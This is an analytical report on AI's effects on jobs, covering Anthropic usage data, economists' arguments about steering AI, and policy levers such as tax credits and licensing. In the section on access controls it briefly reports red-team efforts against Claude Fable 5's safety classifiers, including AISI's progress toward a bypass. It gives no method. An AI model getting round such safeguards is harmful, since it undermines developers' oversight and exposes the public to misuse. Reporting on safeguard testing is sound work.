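Two organisations that use AI handled document checking differently. One company introduced an agent to compare documents with its approval rules, then cut its planned hiring of reviewers by more than 90%. At a law firm where AI could already draft some legal documents, junior lawyers began reviewing the drafts alongside senior colleagues so that they would still develop judgement. Management clearly influenced both outcomes, but the work also differed. Approval rules are already written down, whereas much of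 legal judgement is not, and a law firm that stops training juniors will eventually run short of senior lawyers.

Managers also decide who benefits from the time saved. Huxiu reports that among uses with a clear benefit, 55% raised the company's output, 19% cut its costs and 7% directly benefited employees. Only 1% gave people more rest. One executive discovered that staff were hiding the ten hours a week AI saved them because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs. *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs* (Cawley, 2026) describes managers elsewhere who moved people towards tasks that AI could not yet do, which protects those workers only until AI can do the new tasks too.

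Assistance and reduced hiring can also occur together in one firm. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic employees, found that staff produced more as they adopted new AI tools, even when the researchers followed the same person over time. Over roughly the same period, junior recruits fell from nearly 30% of technical hires to 9%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), and hiring managers put more weight on autonomy and judgement than before. The same agents assisted experienced staff and took over work that might have justified hiring beginners. Researchers quoted in the Guardian questioned the motives behind the report, since Anthropic was preparing to list on the stock market. Few other employers have reorganised so thoroughly around AI.

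### Demand, errors and company data

The evidence is strongest that the task and the product influence how people use a model, because both patterns appear in very large samples. But nobody has fully separated either influence from differences among the people who choose those tasks and products. The evidence that management's choices matter comes mainly from interviews. Three other factors probably matter too, but there is less evidence for them.

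Demand for output determines whether a more productive worker costs somebody else a job:

workers needed = output the firm can sell / output per worker

If a firm's ten analysts write 100 reports a month and AI raises each analyst's output by half, the firm needs only about seven of them to write 100 reports. It keeps all ten only if clients want 150. AI that only augments workers can therefore still reduce employment when demand is limited. Automating some tasks doesn't necessarily reduce employment if lower prices bring in many new customers. This is consistent with the interviews, in which companies were growing but output per worker was growing faster at many of them. One start-up said that without AI it would need four times as many employees.

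When errors are costly, an employer has more reason to pay people to check the model's work, as in the earlier 20-step example. The evidence for this from actual use is indirect. Peter McCrory, an Anthropic economist, told Axios that Claude tends to struggle most with the most complex tasks people give it, which makes human direction more valuable on those tasks (*Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse*, Axios, 2026).

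In the June edition, work conversations on tasks from the best-paid third of occupations had 1.53 times as many turns as those from the worst-paid third, so people stayed more involved in the more valuable work. But wages are only a rough guide to how much harm a mistake would do. Checking also takes time. Wilmers and colleagues calculated that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have built tools to monitor the agents in response, an approach that makes most sense where an occasional missed error does little harm.

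Access to company data is the factor with the least evidence behind it. Huxiu describes a chief investment officer who found that AI-generated financial forecasts rested on outdated assumptions, an error that only someone who knew the business could catch. A model connected to the firm's current figures might have avoided the mistake, and the firm could then have used it either to give its analysts better first drafts or to employ fewer analysts.

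## What do economists say about choosing the direction of AI?

Tasks, products and managers all influence how a model affects jobs, so the same abilities can have different economic effects. The best-known economic case for steering AI, *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026), relies mainly on this point. It accepts the first premise of the steering argument, that AI acquires capabilities nobody explicitly engineered, and counts this in AI's favour because a system that has learned from examples can advise people on work that requires judgement, whereas older software could only follow rules.

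They define pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. In their account, expertise is worth a lot only if some valuable activity requires it and few people have it. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but a guard learns the job in one to three days and earns about $40,000 a year, while a controller needs years of training and earns about $145,000. A technology can therefore make workers much more productive and still lower their pay, if it lets many other people do the same work.

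### Five types of technological change

Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies by their effect on the value of expertise. Four of their five examples come from electrical work.

| Type | What it does | Example | Clearly pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | makes workers better at tasks they already do | an electric cable stripper replaces a manual one | no, could go either way |
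| Capital-augmenting | makes machines better at tasks they already do | a lighter, faster cable stripper | no, could go either way |
| Automating | moves tasks from workers to machines | a robot that installs cable | no, it devalues expertise |
| Expertise-levelling | lets less expert workers do tasks that others did before | a clip-on sensor that measures blood oxygen, replacing a laboratory test | no, some workers gain and others lose |
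| New task-creating | creates work that requires new expertise | fibre-optic cabling | yes |

A better tool does not necessarily benefit the person who uses it. If an electrician installs 50% more cable in an hour but the price per metre falls by 40%, hourly revenue drops by 10%. Fibre optics avoided this problem because buildings needed a kind of work that nobody had sold before. New tasks also raise labour's share of income, the part of an economy's output that goes to workers instead of owners of capital. Automation lowers that share, and the other types have small or uncertain effects on it.

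This classification does not match the division between automation and augmentation in Anthropic's data. Anthropic counts a conversation as augmentation when someone works through a spreadsheet with Claude, but the economic effect may be labour-augmenting or expertise-levelling. A high share of augmentation is therefore weak evidence that AI is pro-worker in Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson's sense.

Their main example is a set of three imagined AI tools for the 161,000 aircraft mechanics in the United States, whose median pay is $79,000. One tool watches through a camera on the worker's helmet and gives instructions so complete that anyone who can use a screwdriver can follow them. Airlines would have no reason to keep paying for training the job no longer required, so wages would fall even if airlines hired more people. Another tool suggests tests and repairs to a trained mechanic, completes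 the paperwork and creates practice cases. It would help mechanics solve rarer problems but also let beginners compete with experienced colleagues.

Only the last of the three, which retrains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft, counts as unequivocally pro-worker. It displaces no workers because, by assumption, almost nobody does that work yet. But the growth of spaceflight creates the new tasks, and the software only helps people learn them. If the industry already had thousands of technicians, the same software would be expertise-levelling. Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge this when they imagine today's trainees complaining about a later version that trains their competitors even faster. So how a tool is classified can depend on the labour market as well as on its design.

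They also expect collaboration to suit AI better than automation in many jobs, because AI is less trustworthy than conventional software when it acts alone. An automated system has to be nearly flawless, but a tool that assists a person can be useful even if it misses things, as a stethoscope is to a doctor. As in the earlier 20-step task, this argument weakens as models become more reliable.

### Why markets might build too little pro-worker AI

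Acemoglu and colleagues offer several reasons why profit-seeking firms may prefer automation to pro-worker tools, even if those tools make employees more productive. One concerns rents, the extra pay that employees can earn over what they could get elsewhere when their knowledge is essential to a profitable product. Managers can recover some of this money for shareholders by making those employees easier to replace, even if production becomes less efficient. Suppose a product earns $100 million before wages, and employees receive $50 million of that. A technology that reduced earnings to $95 million and wages to $40 million would increase profit by $5 million while making the economy poorer. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research finding that firms aim automation at tasks whose workers earn such rents.

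Developers have their own reasons to favor automation. The leading ones already know how to build and sell it, and start-ups that depend on their models and customers tend to follow. Acemoglu and colleagues also blame the field's ambition to create artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that exceed people at everything. They consider other explanations, including that pro-worker tools may be less profitable or that firms expect AGI to make such tools obsolete, but doubt that these fully explain the focus on automation.

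The mechanism is plausible, and *Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) gives a general model in which differences in profit margins and harms to third parties turn innovation away from what would benefit society most. But how much the mechanism affects AI is uncertain. Acemoglu and colleagues have only anecdotal evidence that most investment in workplace AI goes to automation. In the Hamilton Project edition of their paper, they write that market failures lead to systematic underinvestment in pro-worker AI, but in the abstract of the National Bureau of Economic Research edition, they write only that the failures may do so.

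Acemoglu and colleagues describe pro-worker AI as a different vision for using existing and emerging technologies. One of their examples is Empowerment Companion, an assistant that reads work orders, advises cleaners on problems such as grease stains and checks the finished work by camera. They guess that its technology differs little from that of the app Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss its delivery drivers. They think the two differ in intention, and they cannot say whether employers will eventually find it more profitable to use the cleaning assistant for surveillance too.

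At a panel discussion, however, Acemoglu said that pro-worker tools need specialised data and different architectures from general-purpose models, according to MIT Sloan's *Pro-worker AI doesn't just happen. Companies need to act*. If that is right, developers' control over abilities matters a great deal. But if pro-worker AI differs only in how people use the technology, the steering argument could be right about models and still wrong about the economy.

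### When steering beats redistribution

A government could also let firms automate as much as they like and compensate the workers who lose out. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021), in *Steering Technological Progress*, asked when a government should change the technology instead. In their model, people own labour, capital or both, and earn the market price for each. Output depends on these resources and on the technology, which the model represents by a set of numbers, A.

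Firms in a competitive market choose the technology that produces the most. A planner who could move money between people at no cost would choose the same technology and divide the proceeds fairly, so the planner would have no reason to steer. If the planner cannot move money at all, the choice of technology is the only way to change people's incomes. The planner then accepts somewhat lower output if this raises the earnings of the neediest people enough.

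In one application, A is the share of tasks that machines do:

output = (capital / A)^A × (labour / (1 − A))^(1 − A)

Owners of capital receive a share A of the output, and workers receive the rest. The table applies the formula to an invented economy with 50 units each of capital and labour.

| Share of tasks automated | Output | Workers' income | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
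| 40% | 98 | 59 | 39 |
| 30% | 92 | 64 | 28 |
| 20% | 82 | 66 | 16 |

Firms would automate half the tasks. Limiting automation to 40% would reduce output by 2 units but raise workers' income by 9, to 59, leaving owners with 39. If a government could transfer 9 units from owners to workers without losses, it would do better to leave the technology alone, because workers would still get 59 and owners would keep 41. But taxes and benefits cost money to run and can weaken incentives. If more than about 18% of the money taken from owners were lost in these ways, limiting automation to 40% would be the better way to get workers to 59.

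A smaller change needs much less justification. Automating 49% of tasks instead of 50% reduces output by only 0.02% and raises workers' income by about 2%, so a transfer would have to lose less than 2% to match it. Korinek and Stiglitz (2025) derive the general condition in a later version of the paper. In words, the planner should steer until

output lost by steering a little further = sum over everyone of (marginal cost of transfers × change in earnings)

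If transfers cost nothing, the right-hand side is zero and the planner maximises output. If they do have a cost, combining redistribution with some steering is better than redistribution alone, provided that the technology can raise the earnings of people who would otherwise need support. The case for steering gets stronger as the safety net becomes less efficient.

According to Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), the benefits of steering first rise as technology devalues labour, then fall beyond a critical threshold, where policy should shift towards redistribution. When the market pays very little for labour, even a technology that favours workers can add little to their income. In the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation*, Korinek presents steering as a way to buy time while societies create other ways of distributing income.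 One such way is a universal payment that would start small and grow with income from sources other than labour.

The model also implies that AI assistants can lower wages. If capital and labour work best in fixed combinations, making each worker more productive is like adding workers without adding machines. A planner who wanted higher wages would then improve the machines instead. Korinek and Stiglitz often give intelligent assistants as an example of worker-friendly AI, but by their own analysis, whether assistants help workers depends on how much demand for labour increases as it becomes more productive.

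The planner has far more control than any real institution. It sets A directly, or taxes each feature of a technology at exactly the right rate, and it knows how every choice will affect every group's earnings. Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge the practical difficulties and offer their results as a guide to which direction is desirable. The results assume that somebody can choose the technology, so they don't refute the claim that developers cannot choose what their AI models can do. But A in the automation example describes how the whole economy divides up its tasks, and a government could influence that without changing any AI model, for instance through the cost of employing people.

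### Gans on expertise and scarcity

The economist Joshua Gans shares the aim of spreading the gains from technology but finds a paradox in the definition of pro-worker AI. Under that definition, a technology should expand what workers can do and make their expertise more valuable, but expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce. When a tool gives more people a skill, those who already had it may lose income.

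Gans, who works in education, compares this with schooling. When few people could read and write, those people had an advantage, which universal schooling ended. Under the five types, schooling is expertise-levelling and its effect on workers is mixed, but Gans has never heard anyone call it bad for workers.

The value of a skill depends on demand as well as supply. The title "data scientist" dates from 2008. By 2024, 246,000 people in the United States had that job, at median pay of $113,000, according to Acemoglu and colleagues. The skill remained well paid even as many more people acquired it, because the spread of digital data created so much work for them. New tasks can therefore help resolve the paradox, at least until the supply of trained people catches up.

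The comparison with education is harder to answer. Acemoglu and colleagues say that technologies outside their pro-worker category can still be good for society, so calling schooling "mixed" would not mean opposing it. But that makes the category a poor guide to what governments should support. A tool that let nurses do some of a doctor's work might lower doctors' pay, raise nurses' pay and make treatment cheaper. Many people would want a government to encourage it, although it is not clearly pro-worker. Korinek and Stiglitz avoid this problem by weighting each group's gain by how much the group needs the money, and the planner in their model might well favour such a tool.

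Gans also objects that nobody can reliably classify a technology in advance. Acemoglu and colleagues hope that an AI tool which diagnoses pupils' difficulties will make teachers' expertise more valuable, but it might instead be expertise-levelling, enabling more people to teach well. Supporters of steering can disagree even about existing technologies. Korinek and Stiglitz use satellite navigation as an example of AI that complements labour, since it lets people who don't know a city work as drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues decline to call ride-hailing apps pro-worker for much the same reason. Employment of taxi drivers and chauffeurs in the United States rose by around 60% between 2000 and 2018, while their average earnings fell relative to everyone else's.

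Gans has also argued, with Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb, that automating a task can augment workers. TIME's *A hidden upside of AI automation* summarises their point that when a machine takes over a specialised task, less-skilled people may be able to do the rest of the job. For example, navigation tools automated knowledge of the streets, which let many more people drive for a living.

Other critics use past technologies to support the argument about prediction. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) cites cash machines, which people expected to eliminate bank tellers. Instead, branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and moved tellers into customer service. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI: To Steer or Not To Steer* discusses telephone operators. Mechanical switches displaced many of the women who did this job, and those who found other work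 often earned less. But later cohorts of young women found jobs elsewhere without a large fall in wages, and the switches led to modern digital networks. The group concludes that governments should help displaced workers instead of trying to stop such inventions.

Prediction is harder still for AI models because their abilities are not specified in advance. Someone classifying a new model, unlike someone classifying a cable stripper, has to forecast what it can do, who will use it and how prices and hiring will respond. This uncertainty favours measures that people can revise as they learn more. It does not always favour leaving the market alone, because firms that invest in automation are also guessing. Gans's own formal work is consistent with this: *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) finds that making developers liable for harm after it occurs often works better than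 restricting technologies in advance.

Gans would accept a case for steering that identified something the market fails to price, as it once failed to price pollution. He thinks Acemoglu and colleagues spend too little time identifying such a failure, and that many of their policies have no clear connection to one. In principle, the argument about rents is the kind of case he asks for, because it explains why firms would choose a technology that makes the economy as a whole poorer. Korinek and Stiglitz found the same incentive in their own model, where firms give up some efficiency to make workers more replaceable. There is still no estimate of how much of the investment in AI this incentive explains.

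### Mechanize's case that nobody can choose

Gans doubts that governments can pick the right direction. The founders of Mechanize, the start-up that calls the choice between assistance and automation a false one, doubt that there is more than one direction to pick. This view is called technological determinism. In *The future of AI is already written*, the founders compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but cannot change where it ends up (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025).

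Barnett and colleagues begin their historical evidence with simultaneous invention. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process the industry still uses to make aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray submitted documents for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Engineers in Britain and Germany each built a jet engine in the late 1930s. Barnett and colleagues also estimate that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, two years before OpenAI trained GPT-4.

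Barnett and colleagues also compare societies that had no contact with each other. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separate for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated farms, cities laid out in grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.

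Societies have restricted some technologies, including nuclear power. Barnett and colleagues argue that nuclear power was easy to give up because coal and gas do the same job. Nuclear weapons have no comparable substitute, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery in the early 19th century also failed, as did American restrictions on encryption in the 1990s. Barnett and colleagues expect full automation to be hard to prevent, as nuclear weapons were, because it has no comparable substitute either. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only one room at a time, whereas a company with a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms at once.

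Simultaneous invention is good evidence that no single inventor can prevent an invention that others are also able to make. It is much weaker evidence that the direction of technology is fixed, because it shows only that several people pursued the same opportunity, not that they had no others. The examples also leave out useful devices that were equally possible but that nobody tried to make.

Drago challenges the comparison with the Aztecs. They put wheels on children's toys but had no carts, and the Incas loaded goods onto llamas but never hitched them to wagons. Later builders could not reproduce the Romans' exceptionally durable concrete for nearly two thousand years. Societies with similar knowledge therefore did not always use it in similar ways. But Drago agrees that lacking wheeled transport held the Aztecs and Incas back, and carts became common in Mexico once Europeans arrived.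 Isolation may let societies follow paths that competition would close off, and AI companies compete intensely.

The history of labour's share of income is some of the best evidence that technology can develop in different directions. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, labour's share rose in the United States during the first eight decades of the 20th century and has fallen over the past four. In American manufacturing, it fell from 74% in 1981 to 46% in 2016. If technology always moved steadily towards automation, labour's share should have been falling since the Industrial Revolution. Richer regions also tend to have higher labour shares than poorer ones, even though they use more machines.

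Acemoglu and colleagues attribute most of the difference to new tasks. In 2018, more than six in ten American workers had a specialty that did not exist in 1940. From 1940 to 1980, much of this new work was in skilled factory and office jobs, the same fields that machines were transforming. After 1980, it shifted towards professional and managerial jobs, which workers displaced from factories and offices could rarely get without a degree.

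This history contradicts the strongest form of determinism by showing that technology can affect workers in different ways, but it does not show that anybody chose those effects. British weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early 19th century, and wages later recovered partly because railways and new industries needed skilled staff. Investors built the railways to make money, and better wages were a side effect.

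The claim that technology can be steered deliberately needs different evidence, and Drago's strongest examples are the Moon landings and the subsidies for renewable energy. Barnett and colleagues can reply that solar panels could fully replace a coal plant because the electricity is the same from either source. For the comparison to hold, employers would have to see collaborative AI as a similarly close substitute for full automation. They may do so where customers want a person involved or where mistakes have serious consequences, but probably not for routine work that a model can do reliably on its own.

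Both sides in this exchange have commercial interests. Mechanize ends its essay by recruiting engineers, and Drago's company is betting on AI that keeps people in work. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) describe the leading debates about AI's future as largely philosophical disagreements about the history of technological change. That may be why new historical examples rarely change anyone's mind. But the disagreement is partly about how much training a model to assist people also improves its ability to replace them, which researchers could measure.

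### How spillover limits the choice

A simple model shows why this quantity matters. It is this reference's own illustration and does not come from any of these economists. Suppose that a developer has one unit of effort. It spends a share x on the ability to assist people, a, and the rest on the ability to replace them, r. A fraction s of the effort spent on either ability also improves the other. Then

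a = x + s(1 − x)

r = (1 − x) + sx

a − r = (2x − 1)(1 − s)

With an even split, x is 0.5 and the abilities are equal. The table shows what happens if the developer moves all its effort to assistance.

| Spillover, s | Both abilities, even split | Assisting ability, all effort on assistance | Replacing ability, all effort on assistance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
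| 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Without spillover, the developer can build an excellent assistant that cannot replace anyone. With spillover of 0.9, even a complete change of priorities creates a gap of only 0.1. In Korinek and Stiglitz's terms, the planner would then be choosing among very similar models.

Growth makes the limit clearer. If the developer's total effort doubles every year, its replacing ability keeps rising even when it works only on assistance, unless s is zero. Compared with a developer that splits its effort evenly, it reaches the same replacing ability later by

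delay in years = log₂((1 + s) / 2s)

The delay is about two and a half years if s is 0.1, seven months if s is 0.5 and four weeks if s is 0.9. Nobody knows the value of s, so steering could give workers a useful amount of time or almost none.

Researchers have measured spillover between subjects such as mathematics and programming, but not between assisting workers and replacing them. The value of s probably depends on how the developer improves assistance. Training a model to ask better questions seems to add little to its ability to solve problems alone, so s may be low. Training it on experts' corrections could make s high, because those corrections teach it to do the experts' work. Spillover may also be stronger in one direction than the other. If a developer works only on assistance, only the spillover from assisting to replacing matters.

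If assisting and replacing are the same ability, as the identity argument holds, a developer cannot divide its effort between them, so x and s have no meaning. Setting s to 1 gives the same practical result, because a and r are then equal however the developer divides its effort.

The economic model also leaves out how employers use AI. If a job requires a replacing ability of 0.8, an employer can automate it with an AI system that scores 0.9 for replacement, even though the system scores 1 for assistance. Another employer could use the same system to help its staff take on harder work, even if the system's replacement score, s, were 1.

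## Which means of influence act on use, and who holds them?

If one employer can use an AI system to replace staff and another can use the same system to help them, anyone who influences employers' choices can influence AI's economic effects without changing what the system can do. Developers have some of this influence because they design products, set prices and decide whom to serve. Governments have more, through taxes, licensing and software purchases, and workers can bargain with employers or lobby for laws. Few of these measures require a developer to raise or remove one ability independently of the others. Most are too new for anyone to have measured their effects.

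### Products, prices and terms of use

A developer chooses what an agent does by default. An accounting agent could stop after each stage to show its assumptions, or carry on until the accounts are finished. In the comparison of Claude's products, people handed over more of their work in Claude Code than in chat, even for the same kinds of work, which suggests that such choices matter.

Companies that build on a general model make similar choices. The electrical services company Schneider Electric has an assistant that suggests repairs to electricians and drafts maintenance reports for engineers to correct. Acemoglu and colleagues report that the assistant halved the average time engineers needed for a report, but they have no data on wages. Defaults have little effect on a business that connects its own software to a model, because the business writes its own instructions.

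Prices are hard to aim at one kind of use. In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 at $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million tokens of output. A job with a million tokens of input and 100,000 of output would cost

1 × $10 + 0.1 × $50 = $15

If an employee paid $40 an hour would need three hours for the same job, the price would have to rise eightfold before the employee became cheaper. Many people who use the model as an assistant would stop using it long before that.

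A developer could instead charge more for API use, which may not involve a person, than for subscriptions, which usually belong to an individual. Anthropic's launch plan for Fable 5 gave API customers full access from the first day, while subscribers were due to lose their included access after two weeks and then pay for usage. Anthropic's reason was limited computing capacity, but the plan shows that the company can treat the two groups differently.

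A developer could also forbid customers to use its model to replace staff, but it would struggle to enforce the rule because it sees only their requests to the model, not their payrolls. Anthropic keeps business customers' traffic with its strongest models for 30 days to look for misuse. That may expose a hacker, whose aims show in the requests, but a company's decision not to hire anyone next year would not show up there. Anthropic also promises not to train new models on this traffic. Such promises could matter a great deal to workers who fear that their corrections will train a model to replace them.

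### Advice to customers

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that businesses can use AI to save costs, by doing the same work with fewer people, or to innovate, by doing more with the same number. He wrote that there "may be some room" to steer customers towards innovation, because large companies adopt AI inefficiently and their early choices affect their later ones. But he expected the market to produce both eventually, and thought any competitive AI company would have to serve some of both. He claimed only that this kind of steering might buy time.

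He returned to the subject in May, when Fortune (2026) quoted him as saying that doing more with the same resources "requires creativity". Doing more also requires customers who will buy the extra output. A payroll department, for example, has little use for twice as many payslips.

In June, Anthropic (2026) gave more specific advice in its *Economic Policy Framework*. The framework suggests that companies decide in advance what to do with the time AI frees, retrain people as their roles change and redesign junior jobs. Anthropic says it supports this with training and with tools for measuring how well a customer's staff use AI.

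Nobody has shown that such advice changes what customers do. Many of the companies in Anthropic's interviews were hiring less, but they might have cut hiring further without the advice. Anthropic could find out by offering the advice to a random half of its new business customers and comparing the two halves' staffing and output a year later. It has committed $200 million to research that includes trials of public policies, according to its *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

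### Controlling access while the ability remains

Developers have controlled access most tightly where they fear attacks. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software. Two months later it offered a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to everyone. Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 share an underlying model and differ only in their safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

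Separate AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable 5. If they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing model, a weaker model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead and the user receives a notice. Fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on cyberattack tasks. Outside testers in a bounty programme spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a general way around the safeguards, although Britain's AISI made progress towards one in a short test.

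Anthropic's approach therefore had much of the effect on the public that removing the ability would have had, while approved defenders could still use it. By contrast, Moonshot's cuts to the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro left most of the new hacking skill available to anyone who downloaded the model. But Anthropic's method works only while the developer runs the model on computers it controls.

Governments can use the same control. On June 12, three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended both models because of a US export-control order. The government had first barred foreign nationals from using them, according to Fortune (2026), and access returned after about two weeks of talks with the Commerce Department. The order shows how fast a government can cut off a closed model, but it was crude because the suspension also stopped harmless office work.

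Dangerous biology requests are hard to tell apart from useful ones. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating toxic components of snake venom, and anyone making a live vaccine has to grow the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives these examples to explain why Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked. By August the company had rewritten the classifier's rules, retrained it and cut the number of switches to a weaker model by about 85%. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so professional drug researchers could not yet rely on Fable 5.

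Ordinary work would be much harder to sort. An accountant checking her own reconciliation of two ledgers may send the same request as a firm that has just dismissed its accountant. If the requests are identical, a classifier that blocks 80% of those from firms replacing staff also blocks 80% of those from people who want help. A developer might look for other signs, such as thousands of similar requests with no human reply between them, but a firm may also run large batches to prepare material for its employees.

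Blocking requests is also harder to justify for office work than for biology. Anthropic accepted many false alarms in biology because a single misuse could be catastrophic, and the blocked topics made up a small part of its business. Automating a single office task, such as reconciling a ledger, does no comparable harm, and office work is a large part of what customers pay for. Developers could instead choose customers by who they are, as Glasswing does, rather than by what they ask. For example, a developer might offer its best model early to firms that commit to training junior staff. It would then have to check that the firms did the training, and firms that refused could buy from a competitor.

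### Taxes on labour and machines

An employer compares costs after tax, so the tax system can make automation profitable even when it is wasteful. Suppose a task costs $100 in wages or $110 with AI, and taxes add 25% to the cost of labour and 5% to the cost of software. The employer would pay $125 for the person and $115.50 for the AI, so it would automate the task, but it would keep the person if the tax rates were equal.

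Brookings' *Building pro-worker AI* lists bringing the two closer together as one of nine policies that Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson recommend. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), the economist Revana Sharfuddin sees the same bias in the tax treatment of training, because American businesses can deduct the cost of AI systems immediately but face many restrictions on deducting training. She would let them deduct all job-related training immediately and abolish the $5,250 limit on tax-free help with an employee's education.

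Governments can make these reforms without knowing what any model can do. They matter most when people and AI cost about the same. If AI could do the task for $20 instead of $110, equal tax rates would not save the job.

In 2018, South Korea cut the tax credit that large firms received for investing in automation from 7% to 3%. A $100,000 robot therefore cost $97,000 after the credit instead of $93,000, about 4% more. ITIF (2026), an American think tank that warns against robot taxes, reports that robot installations in Korean industries fell by 28% relative to the same industries in Japan.

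*Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax* (Holtmann, Braun and colleagues) used the reform as a natural experiment and found a sharp fall in automation in industries with many affected firms. But the average effect on employment was not statistically significant, and only firms that had no trouble raising money shifted investment from machines to staff. Less automation therefore does not necessarily mean more jobs, though proposals to tax AI often conflate the two. Robots are also easier to tax selectively than language models. A welding robot does work that a welder would otherwise do, but the same AI subscription may both help an employee and do the work of a former colleague.

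The main weakness of a tax on tokens as a way to steer AI use is that it can be small compared with what employers save by automating. A 10% tax would add $1.50 to the $15 job described earlier, which would hardly influence an employer who saves $105 by automating it. The tax might raise useful money for displaced workers, but it would have to be very high to change whether employers automate. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood have proposed studying such taxes, and Anthropic says they deserve serious study even though they would reduce its own revenue.

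### Paying employers to keep people

Governments can also lower the cost of employing a person. California's Community NEWS Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, gives local newsrooms a tax credit for employing journalists. *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* (Merchant, 2026) gives the rates as $20,000 for each of the first five full-time reporters, $15,000 for each additional one and $7,500 for part-time journalists. Matt Pearce, whose organisation campaigned for the law, says it "literally changes the math of automation".

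Suppose one of the first five reporters costs $70,000 a year, and software and the extra editing it requires would cost $60,000. Without the credit, the newsroom saves $10,000 by replacing the reporter. With the credit, the reporter costs $50,000 and keeps the job. But if the software and editing cost $30,000, the newsroom would still save $20,000 by automating. The state also pays the credit for reporters the newsroom never intended to dismiss.

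Anthropic's framework proposes a credit, paid over several years, for companies that keep their workers and move them into substantially different roles when they adopt AI. The role requirement is meant to avoid paying companies that change nothing. Anthropic concedes that such schemes can prop up unproductive firms and attract fraud. An official would also have to decide whether a bookkeeper renamed a "finance analyst" was really doing a different job.

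South Korea has an employment credit that is not specific to AI. According to KPMG, under rules that generally apply to financial years from January 2026, the credit increases the longer employers retain people. This replaces a requirement that firms repay earlier credits if they reduced their staff. The effect of the change on hiring is not yet known.

Public purchasing works in a similar way, except that the government is the customer. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson want agencies to run prize competitions for pro-worker tools, especially in health care and education, like those of the American defence research agency DARPA. A hospital authority could, for instance, reward the tool that most improved nurses' diagnoses, including on cases they later handled without it. Developers would then have a reason to work on assistance even if private employers preferred automation. But another buyer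 could still use the winning tool to employ fewer nurses, and an agency needs staff who know enough about AI to write the competition rules well.

### Jobs that only a person may hold

Some laws reserve a role for humans. California's SB 928, signed in 2026, requires the instructor of record for a California State University course to be a person. Laws from 2024 and 2025 already set the same requirement for the state's community colleges, according to Senator Sabrina Cervantes' *Cervantes’ Bill to Prevent California State University Faculty from Being Replaced*. A separate law, signed by Governor Newsom on June 30, requires public school staff and contractors to be "natural people", according to EdSource's *California law ensures humans, not AI, are teaching K-12 students*.

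The university law lets staff use AI tools to assist in their work, as the Assembly Committee on Higher Education's *SB 928 (Cervantes)* (2026) notes. By specifying who must hold the post, it separates assisting staff from replacing them, a distinction that developers find hard to build into a model. But it doesn't protect the number of posts, so a university could comply while giving one lecturer an AI tutor and three times as many students. No effect has been measured, and KALW's *New bill would halt AI from replacing Cal State professors* (2026) reported few attempts to replace lecturers, although the university had a $17 million contract with OpenAI.

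Professional licensing gives governments a similar power over many more jobs, since about 24% of American workers hold a licence or certificate. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) lists new laws that forbid lawyers from handing core work, such as drafting briefs, entirely to AI, and that let doctors use their own judgement when AI tools make recommendations. The rule for lawyers may do little to protect paralegals, because a lawyer who carefully reviews an AI system's draft has not handed the work over entirely, even if a paralegal used to write it.

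Licensing can also stop AI from helping workers. If a tool enabled nurses to treat conditions that now require a doctor, the rules on what nurses may do could keep them from using it. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson therefore want looser licensing, including looser limits on the work each profession may do, so that more people can do expert work. Anthropic's framework would make licences easier to get but would not weaken the rules on what licensed workers may do or who supervises them.

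### Disclosure and worker voice

Several American states want to know when AI causes layoffs. In 2025, New York began requiring employers to disclose this in their official notices of large layoffs. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that no employer cited AI in the first year. Yet employers across the country attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of all cuts counted by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas. Although the figures cover different places and kinds of announcement, they suggest that some employers are willing to attribute job cuts to AI in public but not in official notices.

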